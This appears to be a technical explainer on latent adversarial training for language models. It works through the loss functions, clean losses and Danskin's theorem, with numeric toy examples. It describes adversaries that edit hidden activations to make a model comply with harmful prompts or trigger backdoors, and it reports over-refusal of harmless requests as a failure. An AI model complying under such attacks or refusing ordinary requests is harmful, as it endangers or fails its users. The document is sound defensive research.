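| Harry Potter | makes the original text likelier | learns a generic rewrite and unlearns the original | No |
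| Hazardous biology and hacking text | makes the text likelier | lowers $-\sum_j \log(1-p_j)$ over its tokens | No |
| The same text, through activations | makes the text likelier | moves its activations toward a fixed random vector | No |
| Private details | raises $-\log(1-P)$ | lowers $-\log(1-P)$ | Yes |

In the second row, the adversary's and agent's losses use the same token probabilities $p_j$ but weight them differently. Suppose a hazardous phrase has two tokens. One perturbation gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives 0.95 and 0.1. The adversary minimizes $-\sum_j \log p_j$, which is 1.39 for the first perturbation and 2.35 for the second, so it picks the first. The agent's loss is then 1.39, but it would have been 3.10 under the second.

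In the third row, the agent's loss hardly involves outputs. The agent minimizes the squared distance between its perturbed activations and 6.5 times the random vector. A second term, with a weight of 1,200, keeps its unperturbed activations on ordinary text close to those of a frozen copy.

Duddu and He make the adversary's and the agent's objectives exact opposites by having the adversary optimize the away term itself. $P$ is the probability that the output discloses any of the protected details, so the adversary does not have to elicit a particular sentence.

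### The clean loss

The right answer to every harmful prompt in these datasets is a refusal, so an agent that refuses everything gets a nearly perfect perturbed loss. HarmBench added an ordinary fine-tuning loss on normal conversations to preserve the model's usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues say this loss is necessary to keep such a model from refusing all prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues add a clean loss to the agent's side only, and they always compute it with no perturbation present. For their jailbreak experiments it took one of two forms:

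$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}} = -\log P_0(y), \qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{y} P_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}{P_0(y)}.$$

The fine-tuning loss raises the probability of a helpful answer that comes with the dataset. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty compares the agent's whole distribution over possible outputs with that of a frozen copy. Suppose the frozen copy gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent now gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The penalty is 0.085, and it falls to zero once the agent matches the frozen copy again. If the dataset's answer uses the first word, the fine-tuning loss keeps pushing that word's probability toward 1.

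Whether fine-tuning or the KL penalty works better depends on the data. If the answers in the dataset are worse than what the model would have written, fine-tuning on them makes the model worse, whereas the KL penalty only discourages it from changing. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest this as a reason for using the KL penalty on Llama-3, and they generally got better results with it. For backdoors, they instead used the DPO loss, computed without perturbations, on pairs of helpful and unhelpful replies.

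The KL penalty also depends on which model's distribution it averages over. Sheshadri and colleagues use the frozen copy's, while Duddu and He use the agent's. Suppose the frozen copy gives two good answers a probability of 50% each, and the agent now gives one of them 99% and the other 1%. The penalty is 1.61 in Sheshadri and colleagues' version and 0.64 in Duddu and He's. The first version penalizes an agent more for dropping some of its old answers, as an agent that has started refusing too often would.

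A clean loss protects only the behavior that its data cover. The HarmBench model was trained with a clean loss, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that it often refused harmless requests sent in the chat format that real users would use. Their test included 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in the model's training set. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds 1,000 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts to the training data.

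Xhonneux and colleagues leave benign data out of the preference version of their loss because they argue that its frozen copy already keeps the agent from drifting. However, the loss uses the frozen copy only on harmful prompts, so any protection for ordinary conversation is indirect.

### One training step in numbers

Suppose an agent can only refuse or comply. Some real tasks are almost this small, such as the agree-or-disagree statements that Merzouk and colleagues use. The agent has two hidden activations, $h$, and complies with probability $\sigma(w \cdot h)$, where the weights $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ are the only trained parameters. A harmful prompt gives $h = (-2, -1)$ and a harmless one gives $h = (1, 3)$.

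1. With no perturbation, $w \cdot h$ is −2 for the harmful prompt and 3 for the harmless one. The agent complies with probability 0.119 and 0.953.
2. The adversary attacks the harmful prompt with an L2 budget of 3. Since the agent must either refuse or comply, Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary loss becomes $-2\log P_\delta(\text{comply})$, and it falls fastest in the direction of $w$. The best perturbation is $\delta = (1.8, 2.4)$, which moves the activations to $(-0.2, 1.4)$. Now $w \cdot (h+\delta) = 1$ and the agent complies with probability 0.731.
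3. The toward term is $-\log 0.269 = 1.31$. The away term is also 1.31, because with two completions the probability of not complying is the probability of refusing. The perturbed loss is 2.63.
4. Each term rises at a rate of 0.731 as $w \cdot (h+\delta)$ rises. With $\delta$ held constant, as Jermyn proposed, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $1.46 \times (-0.2, 1.4) = (-0.29, 2.05)$.
5. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient gives $w = (0.629, 0.595)$.

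The table shows how likely the agent is to comply before the step, after it, and after a step that also includes the fine-tuning loss on the harmless prompt.

| Prompt | Before | Perturbed loss only | With clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, same perturbation | 73.1% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| Harmful, no perturbation | 11.9% | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| Harmless, no perturbation | 95.3% | 91.8% | 92.1% |

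The step lowered the perturbed loss but made the agent slightly worse in both cases without a perturbation. On the harmful prompt, the second activation is −1 without the perturbation and 1.4 with it, so shrinking its weight helps the agent under attack but makes it worse otherwise.

The clean loss repaired little of the damage, because an agent that already complies with 95% of harmless requests has a fine-tuning gradient close to zero. A KL penalty would have had no effect in this first step, since the agent was still identical to its frozen copy. Both gradients grow as the agent drifts, so in practice the two terms limit the damage over many steps but don't prevent it in any single step.

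### Matching the clean output

The output losses above all score the perturbed output against a supplied answer. A consistency loss instead compares two of the model's own outputs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the general form as the average distance between the model's outputs on two views of the same input, with no labeled target. For latent perturbations, one view is clean and the other is perturbed.

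Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, apply this to attention scores, the hidden numbers that determine how much each word contributes to a text classifier's answer:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_0 \,\|\, P_\delta\big).$$

The adversary raises this divergence and the agent lowers it. The divergence doesn't depend on labels, so Kitada and Iyatomi can also train on unlabeled text, which is much cheaper to collect. The adversary's search has to start from a small random perturbation, because at $\delta = 0$ the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

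Without labels, the loss also doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the agent assigns 90% probability to a wrong label both with and without the perturbation, its consistency loss is zero, while its loss against the right label is at least 2.3. *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding* (2022) accepts predictions as a substitute for labels only where the two are already close, which it considers a fair assumption for pretrained language models. The assumption is much worse for a chatbot with a backdoor. An agent that gives the same output to every input also has zero consistency loss, so the method needs an ordinary task loss as well.

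Chen and colleagues combine both ideas. On harmful prompts, they train the agent to refuse under perturbation. On benign prompts, they also perturb the agent, but use a KL penalty to match its output to the frozen model's unperturbed output. Because that model is frozen, the target can't drift. If perturbations appeared only on harmful prompts, the agent could learn to refuse whenever its activations look unusual. Perturbing it on benign prompts as well penalizes this.

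Chen and colleagues' adversary adds one of several fixed-length vectors to an early layer and measures the average change at a later layer over a batch of harmful prompts. It chooses the vectors to maximize the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of these changes, so it needs no target completion. Two changes of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles, so the adversary favors large changes that differ from each other. Chen and colleagues want this variety because they think adversaries that aim at one fixed completion keep producing the same kind of failure. The agent is trained with the ordinary loss on a refusal, so its objective is not the opposite of the adversary's.

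The similarly named method in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) perturbs the prompt rather than the hidden activations. Its loss trains the model's activations on an adversarially rewritten request to match a frozen copy's activations on the original request.

### Only measuring

The perturbed loss can also be used to test an agent without updating its parameters. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Stephen Casper compared this to the safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building to hold five times its maximum expected load. A building that can hold that much probably has no hidden weakness that would make it fail under an ordinary load.

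Chen and colleagues used the perturbed loss to compare four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, averaging the loss on a refusal over all 512 of their adversary's vectors. The version fine-tuned on refusals with no adversary had the lowest training loss of the four but a much higher loss in this test, and it also complied with jailbreak prompts more often. Its low training loss therefore indicated very little about how it would behave under attack. The test favors the version trained on all 512 vectors, so the jailbreak prompts are the fairer comparison between the versions trained with an adversary.

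## Treating the perturbation as a constant

Changing the agent's parameters $\theta$ affects the perturbed loss in two ways. The agent handles any given perturbation differently, and the adversary's search ends at a slightly different perturbation. If $\delta(\theta)$ is the perturbation the search finds for parameters $\theta$, the full derivative is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} L(\theta, \delta(\theta)) \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{direct term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}}_{\text{response term}}.$$

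The direct term is the rate at which the loss would change if the perturbation stayed the same. The response term, also called the implicit gradient, adds the effect of the perturbation changing. A constant-perturbation update uses only the direct term.

Jermyn prescribed this update without arguing for it. It takes less computation because it leaves out the response term, whose factor $d\delta/d\theta$ has an entry for every pair of an edited activation and a parameter. For one token's 4,096 activations in a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 29 trillion entries. Some algorithms keep the response term without writing out all these entries, but ordinary LAT drops it. A theorem from the 1960s shows when dropping it does no harm.

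An agent with two parameters is enough to see both the harmless cases and the harmful ones. Its earlier layer produces the activation $w$, the adversary adds $\delta$, and its later layer multiplies the result by $v$. The output is $v(w+\delta)$, the target is 1, and the loss is the squared error:

$$L = \big(v(w+\delta) - 1\big)^2, \qquad |\delta| \le 0.5.$$

Suppose $v = 1$ and $w = 0.8$. Adding 0.5 gives an output of 1.3 and a loss of 0.09. Subtracting 0.5 gives an output of 0.3 and a loss of 0.49, which is the worst the adversary can do. With $\delta$ held at −0.5, the derivatives are

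$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2(0.3 - 1)\,v = -1.4, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2(0.3 - 1)(w + \delta) = -0.42.$$

These are also the full derivatives. If $w$ rises to 0.81, the worst perturbation is still −0.5, so the response term is zero. The worst-case loss falls from 0.49 to 0.476, which matches a slope of −1.4.

### Detaching the perturbed activation

In adversarial training on inputs, it doesn't matter whether we treat the perturbation or the whole perturbed input as a constant, because the agent's parameters don't affect the original input. It does matter for a perturbed hidden activation $w + \delta$, because $w$ depends on the agent's parameters. If we treat the whole sum as a constant, no gradient flows back through $w$ to the layer that produced it.

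Software for training neural networks has an operation, usually named "detach" or "stop gradient", that marks a number as a constant. In PyTorch, a common library, the difference comes down to where a bracket goes:

- `g(f(x) + delta.detach())` holds the perturbation constant and trains both $f$ and $g$.
- `g((f(x) + delta).detach())` holds the perturbed activation constant and trains only $g$.

In the example, both lines give a derivative of −0.42 for $v$, but the first gives −1.4 for $w$ and the second gives 0. Both compute the same output and loss, so the mistake doesn't show up in the loss at that step. Jermyn described treating the Surgeon's "modifications" as constants, which is what the first line does.

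Detaching isn't always a mistake. In early experiments, Szegedy and colleagues trained the layers above each perturbed layer on a stored pool of examples, which had much the same effect as detaching. An agent can also learn to ignore a harmful switch by changing only the layers after it. But detaching is more harmful when the adversary edits several layers. If the adversary edits layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of a 32-layer model and the experimenter detaches the activations at each, the perturbed loss trains only the parts of the model after the last edit. The other layers learn only from the clean loss, if there is one.

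Detaching the perturbed activation would give the correct derivative if the adversary could set the activation to any value between 0.3 and 1.3, whatever $w$ was. Changing $w$ would then not affect the perturbed loss, so the derivative would be 0. The budgets in LAT instead limit how far the adversary can move the activation from the value the agent produced. Raising $w$ therefore moves the whole permitted range upward, and holding only $\delta$ constant takes this into account.

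### Danskin's theorem

The worst-case loss is $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, \delta)$. Danskin's theorem gives its rate of change under these conditions:

- The set $S$ of permitted perturbations is not empty, is compact, and is the same for every $\theta$. For a limit on the norm of finitely many activations, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its own boundary.
- The loss is continuous, and for each fixed $\delta$ it is differentiable in $\theta$.
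- The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta)$ varies continuously as $\theta$ and $\delta$ change together.

Let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of perturbations that reach the maximum. If the parameters start to move in a direction $d$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

$$\phi'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} d \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta).$$

When $S^*(\theta)$ contains a single perturbation $\delta^*$, the worst-case loss has an ordinary gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta^*)$. That is exactly the direct term.

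The loss with the perturbation fixed at $\delta^*$ never exceeds the worst-case loss, and the two are equal at the current parameters. The gap between them therefore has a minimum there. If both losses are differentiable, the gradient of the gap is zero at that minimum, so the two losses have the same gradient there, and we don't need to know how $\delta^*$ changes with the parameters to show this.

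Milgrom and Segal's envelope theorem, from economics, involves the same comparison. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) extends it to many parameters and uses it to train image generators against a second network. That version assumes that the gradient exists. Danskin's theorem doesn't assume this, and in general it gives only rates of change in chosen directions.

The response term can vanish even when the worst perturbation moves. If the perturbation lies strictly inside the budget, the slope of the loss with respect to $\delta$ is zero, since otherwise the adversary could increase the loss. If it lies on the boundary of an L2 budget, it can only move along that boundary. The loss gradient there points straight outward, so this movement has no first-order effect on the loss.

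The two-activation agent from the earlier training step shows this sliding. Its best perturbation was three units long in the direction of the weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, so it turns when the weights do. After a step of size 0.1, the agent has a 67.0% chance of complying with the harmful prompt under the old perturbation and a 67.8% chance under a freshly calculated one. The scores that determine these probabilities differ by 0.037. With a step of size 0.01, they differ by about 0.0003. Cutting the step tenfold shrinks the error roughly a hundredfold, as we'd expect if the response term is zero.

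The theorem applies whether the perturbation enters at the pixels, the word embeddings or a deeper layer. The clean loss doesn't affect the theorem either, because $\delta$ doesn't appear in that loss.

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify training classifiers on perturbed inputs, while conceding that two of its assumptions fail for their networks. The theorem assumes that the loss is differentiable everywhere, but units such as the ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, x)$, have a corner at zero. They argued that these corners take up so little of the space that training will never land exactly on one. The theorem also assumes that the perturbation maximizes the loss, but PGD may find only a local maximum. They still observed that training steadily lowered the loss under attack.

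Compactness is rarely a problem with an ordinary norm budget. It may fail if the adversary chooses a probability distribution over perturbations, and *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) adds assumptions to handle that case. For hidden activations, the requirement that $S$ stay the same is a bigger problem than compactness.

### Budgets that depend on the agent

A classifier's input pixels don't depend on its parameters, so a limit on changes to pixels stays fixed during training. Hidden activations do depend on the parameters, and some ways of setting a perturbation budget make the budget depend on them too. These include clipping perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch, setting the budget in proportion to the current size of a layer's activations, and deriving a cap from the agent's weights, as Jermyn hoped to do.

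In the example, replace the fixed budget of 0.5 with $0.625w$. At $w = 0.8$ the budget is still 0.5, the worst perturbation is still −0.5 and the loss is still 0.49. The constant-perturbation update still gives −1.4 for $w$. But raising $w$ now also gives the adversary more room. The worst perturbation is $-0.625w$, so it becomes more negative at a rate of 0.625, and the full derivative is

$$\underbrace{-1.4}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{(-1.4)(-0.625)}_{\text{response}} \;=\; -1.4 + 0.875 \;=\; -0.525.$$

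The improvement expected from the update is nearly three times what the agent will get. Raising $w$ to 0.9 would lower the loss to 0.36 under the fixed budget, but only to 0.44 under this one. The derivative with respect to $v$ is still correct, at −0.42, because this budget doesn't depend on $v$.

Here the update at least points in the right direction, but with a budget of $1.25w$ it can point in the wrong direction. At $w = 0.8$, the budget is 1, the worst perturbation is −1, the output is −0.2 and the loss is 1.44. Treating the perturbation as a constant gives a derivative of −2.4, so the update raises $w$. The true derivative is +0.6, because the perturbed activation is $-0.25w$ and a larger $w$ moves the output further below the target. Raising $w$ to 0.9 increases the worst-case loss to 1.50.

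One reason to scale the perturbation budget with the activations is to stop an agent from weakening the adversary by making its activations larger. The constant-perturbation update still rewards larger activations as if the budget were fixed. Experimenters can avoid this mismatch by setting the budget from activations measured before training and keeping it fixed throughout. The theorem then applies, but the budget may stop being proportional to the activations as they change.

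If the hard limit is replaced with a penalty on the size of the edit, as Jermyn suggests, the constant-perturbation update is exact for the penalized loss but far too small for the perturbed loss itself. Suppose the adversary maximizes $L - 1.4\delta^2$ with no other limit. At $v = 1$ and $w = 0.8$ it again picks −0.5. Danskin's theorem applies to the penalized loss, because the best edit is never enormous here and a sufficiently large fixed limit would change nothing. The derivative of the penalized loss for $w$ is therefore −1.4, which matches the update. The derivative of the perturbed loss is −4.9, because the adversary's best edit shrinks as $w$ approaches the target and the update ignores this. An experimenter should know which of the two losses the training is supposed to lower.

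### Adversaries with another goal

Danskin's theorem concerns an adversary that maximizes the agent's loss. A targeted adversary might not maximize that loss, even with a perfect search and a fixed budget.

Let the adversary aim for an output of −1, with a budget of 2. At $v = 1$ and $w = 0.8$ it adds −1.8 and gets exactly the output it wants, and the agent's loss is 4. If $w$ rises to 0.81, the adversary adds −1.81 and the output is still −1. The full derivative for $w$ is therefore 0. The constant-perturbation update gives

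$$2(-1 - 1)\,v = -4,$$

and the response term it leaves out is +4. The same thing happens to $v$, with a direct term of +4 and a response term of −4. Detaching the perturbed activation would happen to give the right answer for $w$, since this adversary does determine the activation completely, but it would still give +4 for $v$.

The theorem doesn't apply because −1.8 isn't the perturbation that raises the agent's loss most. Adding −2 would give an output of −1.2 and a loss of 4.84, but this adversary gains nothing from an output below −1.

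Following the true derivative would not help the agent here, however, because it is zero. A constant-perturbation update that changes only $w$, with a step of size 0.1, raises $w$ to 1.2. To keep the output the same, the adversary would then need a perturbation of −2.2, which exceeds its budget. It can only push the output down to −0.8, so the agent's loss falls to 3.24. The update uses the wrong slope but still lowers the loss because the step is large enough to exhaust the adversary's budget. A single step of size 0.01 would not lower the loss, but repeated steps eventually would.

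Among the losses used with language models, the theorem covers the exactly opposed objectives of Assogba and colleagues and of Duddu and He. It also covers the preference loss that Sheshadri and colleagues used against backdoors, because the attacker and the defender rank perturbations in the same order. It doesn't cover the toward and away losses in Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, or Xhonneux and colleagues' attacks on word embeddings.

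The toy case is extreme because its adversary reaches its target without using its whole budget. An adversary that uses up its budget before reaching its target ends up on the boundary of the allowed perturbations, where its perturbation can move only at right angles to the gradient of its own loss. The response term then depends only on the part of the agent's gradient, taken with respect to $\delta$, that lies along that boundary. This part is small if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, as they often should when making a harmful reply more likely also makes the refusal less likely. This is a reason for optimism about targeted LAT, but not a guarantee.

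### When two perturbations tie

This example uses the original adversary, with its fixed budget of 0.5, and $v = w = 1$. Without a perturbation, the output is exactly right. Adding 0.5 gives an output of 1.5 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.5, so both perturbations cause a loss of 0.25. The gradients, listed as $(w, v)$, are $(1, 1.5)$ for $\delta = +0.5$ and $(-1, -0.5)$ for $\delta = -0.5$.

An adversary that returns only one perturbation has to pick one of these, and either choice makes the agent worse.

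| Update | New $w$ | New $v$ | Loss at −0.5 | Loss at +0.5 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Step of size 0.1 on the gradient at +0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.436 | 0.036 | 0.436 |
| Step of size 0.1 on the gradient at −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.137 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| Raise $w$ and lower $v$ by 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.212 | 0.194 | 0.212 |

Each gradient step lowers the loss at the perturbation it was computed for, but raises the loss at the other perturbation too much. Raising $w$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount lowers both losses, but neither gradient alone points in that direction.

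A smaller step doesn't fix this. By Danskin's formula, when two perturbations are tied for worst, the worst-case loss changes at the larger of their two rates. For a step along the negative of the first gradient, the loss at +0.5 falls at a rate of 3.25 per unit of step size, while the loss at −0.5 rises at 1.75. The worst-case loss therefore rises at 1.75, however small the step.

This contradicts a corollary in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues' paper, where they claim that moving the parameters along the negative gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. To prove it, they use Danskin's formula to show that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, and conclude that it must fall in the opposite direction. That would follow for a smooth function, but a maximum over several perturbations can have a crease, where it may rise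 in both directions. In the table's example, the worst-case loss rises at a rate of 3.25 along the first gradient and 1.75 against it.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* and pointed out that the problem persists at any learning rate. Cevher (2023), a coauthor of that paper, gives a simpler case in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. If the loss is $x\delta$ and $\delta$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the worst-case loss is $|x|$. At $x = 0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, and a step against it raises $|x|$. No other direction would have worked either, because $|x|$ is already at its minimum. The two-parameter agent is a more worrying example because a better direction exists and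 the update misses it.

Exact ties are as rare as exact corners of a ReLU when parameters are chosen at random, but training tends to produce them, because lowering the loss at the worst perturbation brings it down to the level of the second worst. In the example, raising $w$ from 0.8 reduces the damage at −0.5 and increases the damage at +0.5 until the two are equal at $w = 1$.

Updates of ordinary size can also overshoot when two perturbations are only nearly tied. Starting from $v = 1$ and $w = 0.8$, one update of size 0.1 lowers the worst-case loss from 0.49 to 0.29. The next overshoots and raises it to 0.48, although the two perturbations never tied exactly.

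Evidence from real networks suggests that near ties are common, at least for perturbations of inputs. Mądry and colleagues kept finding similar losses with PGD, and these came from many different peaks. The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The theorem gives an ordinary gradient when one perturbation is worse than all the others by a comfortable margin, and these results make that less plausible.

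### Combining several attacks

The remedy that Latorre and colleagues propose is Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. It works as follows.

1. Run the attack several times from different starting points, giving perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_M$.
2. Compute the parameter gradient $g_m$ at each perturbation, holding that perturbation constant.
3. Find weights $\alpha_m$, none negative and summing to 1, that make the combined gradient $p = \sum_m \alpha_m g_m$ as short as possible.
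4. Scale $p$ to length 1 and step against it.

Making the combination as short as possible removes the parts where the gradients conflict. If the shortest combination isn't zero, a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss at each of the $M$ perturbations. If it is zero, no direction lowers all $M$ losses to first order.

For the tied agent, the weights are 0.375 on the gradient at +0.5 and 0.625 on the gradient at −0.5:

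$$0.375\,(1,\ 1.5) + 0.625\,(-1,\ -0.5) = (-0.25,\ 0.25).$$

A step against this raises $w$ and lowers $v$ equally, which is the update that worked in the table.

Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on classifiers with perturbed inputs. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small color photographs, DDi made robustness rise faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations using statistics from the current batch. Ordinary PGD training still performed better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, and the researchers say current theory can't explain why. Cevher remarks that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

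The toy agent suggests one reason. We start again at $v = w = 1$ and take eight constant-perturbation steps of size 0.01. The first step uses +0.5, and each later one uses whichever perturbation is then worst. Three steps use +0.5 and five use −0.5, which are exactly the proportions 0.375 and 0.625. Some steps raise the worst-case loss, and the first takes it to 0.268. But after the eighth, $w$ is about 1.02, $v$ is about 0.98 and the worst-case loss is 0.241. Because the ordinary updates alternate between the two perturbations, they average out to nearly the DDi direction, which is never computed.

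This averaging depends on the agent taking small steps and the adversary choosing a new attack before each one. Suppose $v$ stays at 1 and the agent trains $w$ to completion against each perturbation before the adversary moves again. The agent learns $w = 1.5$ against a perturbation of −0.5, which makes the output exactly right. The adversary then switches to +0.5 and causes a loss of 1. The agent learns $w = 0.5$, the adversary switches back, and the loss is 1 again. This cycle never ends, even though $w = 1$ would limit the loss to 0.25. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that this kind of alternation may fail to converge for a linear classifier with perturbed inputs, even though a stable and robust solution exists.

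DDi has also been tested on language, with perturbed word embeddings rather than deeper activations. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports experiments with DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Under an attack that replaces words, the ordinary classifier got 20.4% of reviews right and one trained with PGD on embeddings got 26.7%. The DDi classifier appeared much more robust, getting 61.1% right.

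Most of the gain was illusory. The attack checks how much each change of wording shifts the model's probabilities, but the DDi classifier had become so confident that these barely moved. It gave its chosen label an average probability of 99.97%. To correct for this, the experimenters divided the model's scores by a constant that brought its confidence back to a sensible level. They attacked the rescaled model and then tried the resulting reviews on the original model.

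| Training | Accuracy under attack | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with gradients scaled to length 1 | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| PGD, with gradients scaled to length 1 | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| DDi, 3 attacks of 3 steps | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| DDi, 3 attacks of 5 steps | 55.5% | 31.1% |
| DDi, 3 attacks of 7 steps | 40.1% | 31.2% |
| DDi, 5 attacks of 5 steps | 50.6% | 28.1% |

The scaling in the fourth step of DDi caused the overconfidence, not the choice of direction. Scaling the gradients made a classifier trained without an adversary just as overconfident, and DDi without the scaling produced a confidence of about 97%, much like ordinary training. Presumably, full-length steps keep pushing the scores apart after there is almost no error left to correct.

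The full table is more favorable to DDi than the headline comparison, though. The PGD classifier trained against five-step attacks, while the main DDi classifier trained against three-step attacks. With five steps, DDi is about 6 points ahead of PGD after the correction. Results varied by almost 5 points between runs, so this lead could be luck, but it could also reflect a modest real benefit. Longer attacks helped, but running five attacks instead of three didn't. If that holds more generally, experimenters with spare computation should probably improve the search before adding more searches.

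### An adversary that stops early

PGD may stop before it reaches the worst perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which concerns perturbed inputs, says that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason. It adds that adversarial training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

The accuracy of the constant-perturbation update then depends on how the search takes its steps. Let $v = 1$ and $w = 0.8$, with the original budget, and let the adversary start at zero and take two steps of length 0.1. It stops at −0.2, where the loss is 0.16 instead of the worst-case 0.49. A small change to $w$ doesn't alter the direction or length of those steps, so the perturbation stays at −0.2 and the response term is zero. The update is therefore exact for the loss against this weak adversary.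 The derivative of that loss with respect to $w$ is −0.8, which has the same sign as the worst-case derivative of −1.4 but is smaller in magnitude.

Now suppose the adversary takes a single step equal to half the gradient. It also ends at −0.2, and treating the perturbation as a constant again gives a derivative of −0.8. But the length of this step depends on the error in the clean output, so raising $w$ toward 1 reduces the error and shortens the step. This adds a response term of −0.8, which makes the full derivative −1.6. Two searches can therefore reach the same perturbation but imply different derivatives, so the perturbation alone isn't enough to determine the right one.

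At $v = w = 1$ the clean output is correct, so the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is zero and an adversary that starts its search at $\delta = 0$ stays there. The perturbed loss it finds is 0, both parameter derivatives are 0 and training halts, although a perturbation of 0.5 in either direction would cause a loss of 0.25. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of this kind of failure when discussing Danskin's theorem for non-smooth networks. A valid direction requires at least one optimal perturbation, and a wrong perturbation may produce no direction. Starting from a small random perturbation lets the search move away from zero, as it does for consistency losses.

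A random start can also lead the search to the wrong peak. At $v = 1$ and $w = 0.8$, the loss is lowest at $\delta = 0.2$ and rises on both sides. A search that starts above 0.2 climbs to +0.5, where the loss is only 0.09. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the budget, this happens 30% of the time. The derivatives used in the constant-perturbation update are then +0.6 for $w$ and +0.78 for $v$, and both have the wrong sign. A step of size 0.1 raises the true worst-case loss from 0.49 to 0.61.

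Mądry and colleagues justified training on such local peaks by shrinking the set of permitted perturbations until the peak is the highest point in it. In the example, this could be the interval from 0.2 to 0.5. Danskin's theorem applies within that interval, and the step does lower the loss at +0.5, from 0.09 to 0.02. The step doesn't protect against −0.5, which later searches have to find.

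## Taking the adversary's response into account

An agent that follows the full derivative moves first and accounts for how the adversary will respond to its new parameters. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after a model of two firms in which one, the leader, commits to a decision and the other, the follower, reacts. The leader does best if it works out the follower's reaction before committing. In adversarial training, the leader's decision is the agent's parameters and the follower's reaction is the perturbation.

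The standard objective already has the adversary respond to the agent's parameters, since the maximum over perturbations is inside the minimum over parameters. Computing how the perturbation changes with the parameters only helps when the conditions of Danskin's theorem fail, for example because the adversary stops early or maximizes something other than the agent's loss.

### Three ways to compute the response term

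The response term is the product of $\partial L / \partial \delta$, the slope of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and $d\delta/d\theta$, the sensitivity of the perturbation to the parameters. One backward pass gives the first factor, but the second takes more computation.

*Unrolling* treats the steps of the attack as extra layers of the network and differentiates through them. If each step adds $\eta$ times the gradient to the perturbation, the sensitivity after step $k+1$ is

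$$\frac{d\delta_{k+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{d\delta_k}{d\theta} + \eta\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \delta\, \partial \theta} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \delta^2}\,\frac{d\delta_k}{d\theta}\right).$$

We can try this on the two-parameter agent from the previous section, with output $v(w+\delta)$, target 1, $v = 1$, $w = 0.8$ and a budget of 0.5. The adversary starts with $\delta = 0$ and adds a quarter of the gradient to it at each step.

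| Steps | Perturbation | Sensitivity to $w$ | Direct term | Response term | Full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | 0.500 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 | −0.250 | 1.250 | −0.90 | −1.13 | −2.03 |
| 3 | −0.475 | 2.375 | −1.35 | −3.21 | −4.56 |
| 4 | −0.500 | 0 | −1.40 | 0 | −1.40 |

After three steps, the response term is more than twice the direct term. The fourth step would take the perturbation to −0.81, so the projection returns it to −0.5. A small change in $w$ then no longer changes the perturbation, so the response term drops to zero and the update that treats the perturbation as constant is exact again.

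*Implicit differentiation* ignores the steps and uses only the point where the attack ends. Suppose the adversary maximizes some objective $A(\theta, \delta)$ and its best perturbation lies inside the budget. The slope of $A$ with respect to $\delta$ is zero there, and it has to stay zero as the parameters change. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\delta}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial \delta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial \delta\, \partial \theta}.$$

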